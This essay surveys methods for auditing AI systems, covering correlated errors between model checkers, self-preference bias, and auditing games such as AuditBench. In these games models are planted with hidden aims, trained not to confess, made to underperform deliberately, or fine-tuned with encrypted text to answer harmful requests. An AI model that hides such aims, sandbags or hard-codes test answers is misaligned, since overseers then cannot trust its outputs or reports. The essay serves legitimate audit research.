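In that experiment, the original model would provide a comparison that the damaged model lacks. An external audit, in which people or tools examine the system without relying on its own judgement, has to supply whatever else self-diagnosis lacks.

To audit a model that changes its diagnosis to match the user's suggestion, auditors need comparison cases, because a single answer doesn't reveal the pattern. They also need a standard of correctness that the model did not set, such as laboratory results. If the model's activations contain evidence of the flaw that doesn't appear in its answers, they need access to the activations. Finally, they need a checker that makes different mistakes from the model. Even a careful second doctor will confirm a wrong diagnosis if she learned from the same faulty textbook as the first.

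The limits from computation theory apply to every verifier, so an auditor gains no advantage just from being outside the system. Even an outside standard leaves some questions unsettled, as the dispute over clinical insight shows.

### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A checker reviews every answer and misses 20% of the errors. If its misses are unrelated to the causes of the system's errors, 20 errors go undetected, or 2% of all answers. Now suppose the checker shares the misunderstanding behind half of the errors. It accepts all 50 of those and misses 20% of the other 50, so 60 errors go undetected, or 6% of all answers.

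In general, let e be the system's error rate, s the share of errors that come from a shared misunderstanding, and m the share of the remaining errors that the checker misses. Then

$$\text{errors that pass} = e\,\bigl[s + (1-s)\,m\bigr].$$

An auditor can catch more errors with a checker that doesn't share the system's misunderstanding than with a more careful one that does. Making the checker more careful lowers only m, and even with m at zero, 5% of the answers in the example would be undetected errors. Adding a second checker with the same misunderstanding hardly helps, because 5.2% of the answers would still be undetected errors even if the two checkers' other misses were unrelated. A checker that misses 40% of all errors but doesn't share the misunderstanding would let through only 4%.

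### Checking oneself, a related model or an unrelated one

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how much it matters which language model checks an answer. They had 37 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, judge their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The answers came from nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge.

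The researchers measured how much a checker would help if software kept requesting new answers until the checker accepted one. They call this the verifier gain:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{right})$$

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. A checker accepts 540 of the right answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones. Of the 660 accepted answers, 82% are right, a gain of 22 points over the model's original 60%. If the checker accepted 320 of the wrong answers instead, only 63% of the accepted answers would be right, a gain of 3 points.

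Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Being good at solving problems didn't make a model better at improving its own answers. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from unrelated models. In the two Qwen families examined, training in reasoning similarly reduced the gain from self-checks and increased the gain from checking unrelated models.

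One reason may be that models accept solutions that resemble their own. In 108 pairings of models from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Another possible reason is that some models had already checked their work while solving the problem, and would probably miss the same mistakes a second time. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

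Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic puzzles than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. To check factual answers, an auditor may need a reference book more than another model.

### Different companies, same wrong answers

An AI checker bought from another company may still make the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

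Models from the same company shared more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for which company made each model. If that trend continues, independent checkers will become harder to find as models improve.

Part of this agreement arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would also make people agree more often than chance. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. But when two models really are wrong, their agreement misleads an auditor whatever the cause.

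A majority vote can't correct errors that most voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote couldn't show which one. Shared errors may not fully explain the vote's poor result, because a simple majority also gives the weakest model as much influence as the best.

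The same problem affects forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, though from separate research. If n forecasters make errors of typical size σ that average out to zero, and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, the typical error of their average forecast is

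$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

Averaging three forecasters reduces the typical error by only 8% when their correlation is 0.77, but by 32% when it is 0.2. Adding a second and third opinion can therefore help much more with people than with models, where the gain may be small.

Shared errors also distort the scores a judge gives other models. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and graded the others against its answers. The judge overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had missed. A company that uses an older model to audit a newer one could get both kinds of error.

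### Do models favour their own answers?

A model that judges its own work might also be biased towards it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on requirements that a program can verify, such as writing without commas or producing code that passes a test. For each of 12 models, they calculated

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}.$$

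A ratio of 1 means no bias. On coding problems, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, while the two Claude models in the study had ratios of 1.7 and 1.8. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It rarely passed failing code, but was far more likely to pass it when it had written the code itself. On instructions such as the one about commas, 11 of the 12 models had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. A panel of five judges from different model families reduced the bias without removing it.

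A high ratio doesn't prove favouritism. Suppose a model misunderstands a programming problem, writes faulty code and then approves it. The model may be favouring its own work, or the same misunderstanding may prevent it from detecting the fault. The ratio alone doesn't account for problem difficulty, though Pombal and colleagues report that a bias remains when they control for difficulty and the judge's ability.

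*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these explanations. A judge first chooses between its own wrong or inferior answer and a better one. It then chooses again, with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question in place of its own. If the judge prefers the other model's answer just as often as it preferred its own, favouritism can't explain its choice.

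The researchers applied this comparison to reproductions of four earlier studies. On average, difficulty in judging the question accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, although about half the results still showed a statistically significant bias. The judges included GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, which are older than GPT-5, so the results don't rule out stronger self-preference in newer models.

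A model may misjudge its own work because it favours itself or because the question is too hard for it. Any unrelated judge avoids the first problem, but it helps with the second only if it has knowledge or evidence that the model lacks.

### Auditing games

To find out whether an audit works, researchers need models whose faults they know. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting its reward model. In another game, exchanging text with models was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. Such games are hard to repeat because players who have learned what the fault is can't look for it again.

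AuditBench solves this by using an AI agent that starts afresh each time. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

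The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could converse with each model and use one additional tool. The most successful tools prompted the model in unusual ways:

- Text completion has the model continue a piece of raw text, without the format of a conversation.
- User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- Prefilling supplies the first words of its reply, such as the start of a confession.

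These tools helped a great deal when a second model generated many varied prompts for the agent, but made no difference when the agent had to think of every prompt itself. An audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

| Tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
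| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

By these figures, introspection adapters, at 59%, barely beat the next-best tool, although Shenoy and colleagues reported a larger lead.

The last two rows show that a tool can make an audit worse. Models with altered activations often reported faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Petri's transcripts mostly covered dramatic situations such as sabotage. An agent that had read summaries of them questioned the model only about a third as often as an agent without them, and missed behaviours that it would otherwise have found.

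Sometimes a tool found the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model, given impossible programming problems, wrote code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A tool that reads activations picked up patterns connected with programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable one might get better results from the same tools.

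### Planted faults and natural ones

Success in these games depends heavily on how researchers planted the fault. Text completion with generated prompts found over 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents, probably because a model continuing raw text tends to reproduce material like those documents. A flaw that develops by accident usually has no documents describing it. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

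Planted faults may also be easier to find in a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations. A flaw that grew gradually out of many kinds of training might be more spread out. The evidence from introspection adapters is consistent with this, as they were much worse at revealing behaviours already present in the starting model.

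A planted fault may be too weak to test an audit fairly. If a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, an auditor who finds nothing may not have failed. Before testing a new auditing method, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, using Qwen3 14B as a control. Each model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the control did. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviours more than the original model did, but that is a less demanding standard.

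An agent also gets no credit for reporting a flaw that Llama 3.3 70B had before anyone planted more. Allowing ten guesses makes the success rates look better than they would in practice, because a developer who received ten guesses about a model, at most one of them correct, would still have to investigate all ten.

Auditing games are therefore better at ruling out a method than at certifying one. A tool that can't find a strong planted fault is unlikely to find a subtle natural one, but finding the planted fault doesn't show that the tool will work on a new model, where the task is harder.

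### Finding flaws from predictions alone

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much an auditor can learn without seeing inside a system. They trained eight models, all much simpler than language models, to predict how stroke patients would fare over six months from 25 characteristics such as age and blood pressure. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age.

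The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could invent patients and see the models' predictions, but it wasn't told which of the 32 models had planted flaws. It audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models, listing it as the first problem in 68 of them. The three misses were all for the same flaw, a reversed risk factor with an unusually small effect.

Most of the flaws were large. In the copies that underestimated risk, a patient with a true predicted risk of 50% would get 27%. The instructions also listed the three kinds of problem to look for, although they didn't include the fact that someone had planted them. The study therefore doesn't show how well the auditor would do with an unfamiliar kind of flaw. A simple script also found all 24, but Liu and Yang had written it for these flaws and given it a list of known risk factors.

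The auditor raised many false or trivial alarms. A program could check 1,089 of the auditor's reported problems, and 60% failed the check, which the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failures were real increases in risk, but smaller than the check required. The researchers couldn't find the problem at all in 15% of the checkable reports. The auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of models without a planted flaw.

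These reports were still useful because a program could test each one by collecting more predictions from the model. Auditors could let a language model propose faults and have a program discard the proposals that fail the test. This approach is harder to use on a chatbot. An auditor can vary a patient's age across the whole range while keeping the other 24 characteristics the same, but nobody can cover a chatbot's possible conversations in this way.

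### What activations and training data add

In Liu and Yang's study, access to the weights helped the auditor only a little. The auditor wrote simplified versions of two neural networks that had no planted flaws. These versions reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when the auditor had the weights and 94.7% when it didn't. On AuditBench, tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

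Auditors may still need internal access. Some faults leave almost no trace in the output. In the quantized models, for example, the damage was far easier to identify from activations than from answers. Activations can also suggest where to look. One AuditBench model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in words. It succeeded in 15 of 16 by prefilling with generated prompts, so internal access was helpful here but not essential.

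Training data can help auditors decide whether something a model has learned is true. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the stroke models without planted flaws. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of characteristics. The auditor had often described a model correctly, but the model had learned noise. The share that held rose to 33% when Liu and Yang kept only the relationships they could also confirm in the training data.

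If a language model consistently repeats a false date, its training data might reveal where the date came from. But an auditor would still have to compare the date with an outside source to show that it was false.

Some harmful training is also hard to recognise from the data. A customer who fine-tunes a company's model through a public service can use encrypted text to teach it to answer encrypted harmful requests, and the training examples look either harmless or unreadable. Shenoy and colleagues applied an introspection adapter to nine models trained this way and used a program to make five guesses about each model from its replies. The guesses included the harmful behaviour 57.8% of the time, and in at least one of five attempts for seven of the nine models. The replies never mentioned the encryption, but they revealed evidence in the weights that the models no longer refused harmful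 requests, which someone reading the training data could easily have missed.

### When the test is wrong

An outside standard can also be flawed. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, models fix problems from real software projects, and automated tests check each fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, partly because models had increasingly seen its problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

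That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that were likely to be faulty. The 138 problems made up 27.6% of the set, so the audit found faults in at least 16% of it. Some of the models' apparent failures were therefore caused by faults in the test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum user's audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The two audits may have counted different things, since a vague task can be broken without being unsolvable. In some tasks, the tests required the exact names the original programmers had used, which a model could only guess or remember.

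Faults in a benchmark can also make models look too good. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the tasks.

If 30% of a benchmark's tasks reject every solution that a programmer could reach from the description, a perfect programmer would score 70%. A model that scored 85% would have passed at least half of the broken tasks, which would suggest that it had seen or copied the answers.

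OpenAI has an interest in finding tests that wrongly fail its models, so the forum user's audit is useful support. Auditors can reduce this kind of doubt by setting their rules before they see any results. Liu and Yang did so, but their check was still a poor fit because it measured a model's average behaviour, while many of the auditor's reports were about a particular type of patient. Because Liu and Yang had saved every report, they could later work out why so many had failed.

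### Cost, secrecy and payment

Audits can be expensive, especially when they look for rare faults. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in one conversation in 1,000. If auditors test n conversations typical of its use, the probability that they see no such error is

$$(1 - 0.001)^n.$$

This falls to 5% only at about 3,000 conversations. The software can produce those quickly, and GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 16 minutes to audit a stroke model. Judging the results takes much longer. If an expert has to spend ten minutes reading each conversation, 3,000 of them take 500 hours.

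Auditors can save time by having several models review the conversations and sending the expert the cases on which the models disagree. The expert should also review a random sample of the cases on which they agree, to look for errors that the models share. A model's reports of its own errors can also help auditors choose cases, but they shouldn't treat the absence of a report as evidence that nothing is wrong.

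To protect trade secrets or their users' privacy, developers may refuse access. The AuditBench results suggest a partial solution, because the best tools there didn't require activations. They did require more control than an ordinary chat window gives, such as the ability to write the start of a model's reply, but a developer could provide that without handing over the weights. For faults that show up only in activations, auditors could run their probes on the developer's computers and take away only the results.

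Auditors also need to keep their questions private until the audit is over. If the questions become public, later models may learn the answers in training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Auditors can still publish the method and scoring rules in advance.

An auditor who depends on the developer for future paid work also has a reason to overlook faults or describe them mildly. Developers do much of the testing themselves. OpenAI, for example, reports benchmark results with each new model and says accurate measurement matters for decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling severe risks.

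As a safeguard, a third party could test the auditors by giving them a group of models, some with planted faults, and keeping the list of faults secret until they had reported. An auditor that missed a planted fault or left it out of its report would have to explain why. A regulator could also choose the auditor and collect the fee from the developer, so that the auditor would not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report.

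Planted faults can test an auditor's skill, but they can't guarantee its honesty about the natural faults it finds in a developer's own model, because nobody has a list of those. A second auditor, with a different source of income and different tools, could examine the same model and publish its findings separately. But the two might still miss the same faults if both used the same language model as their checker.
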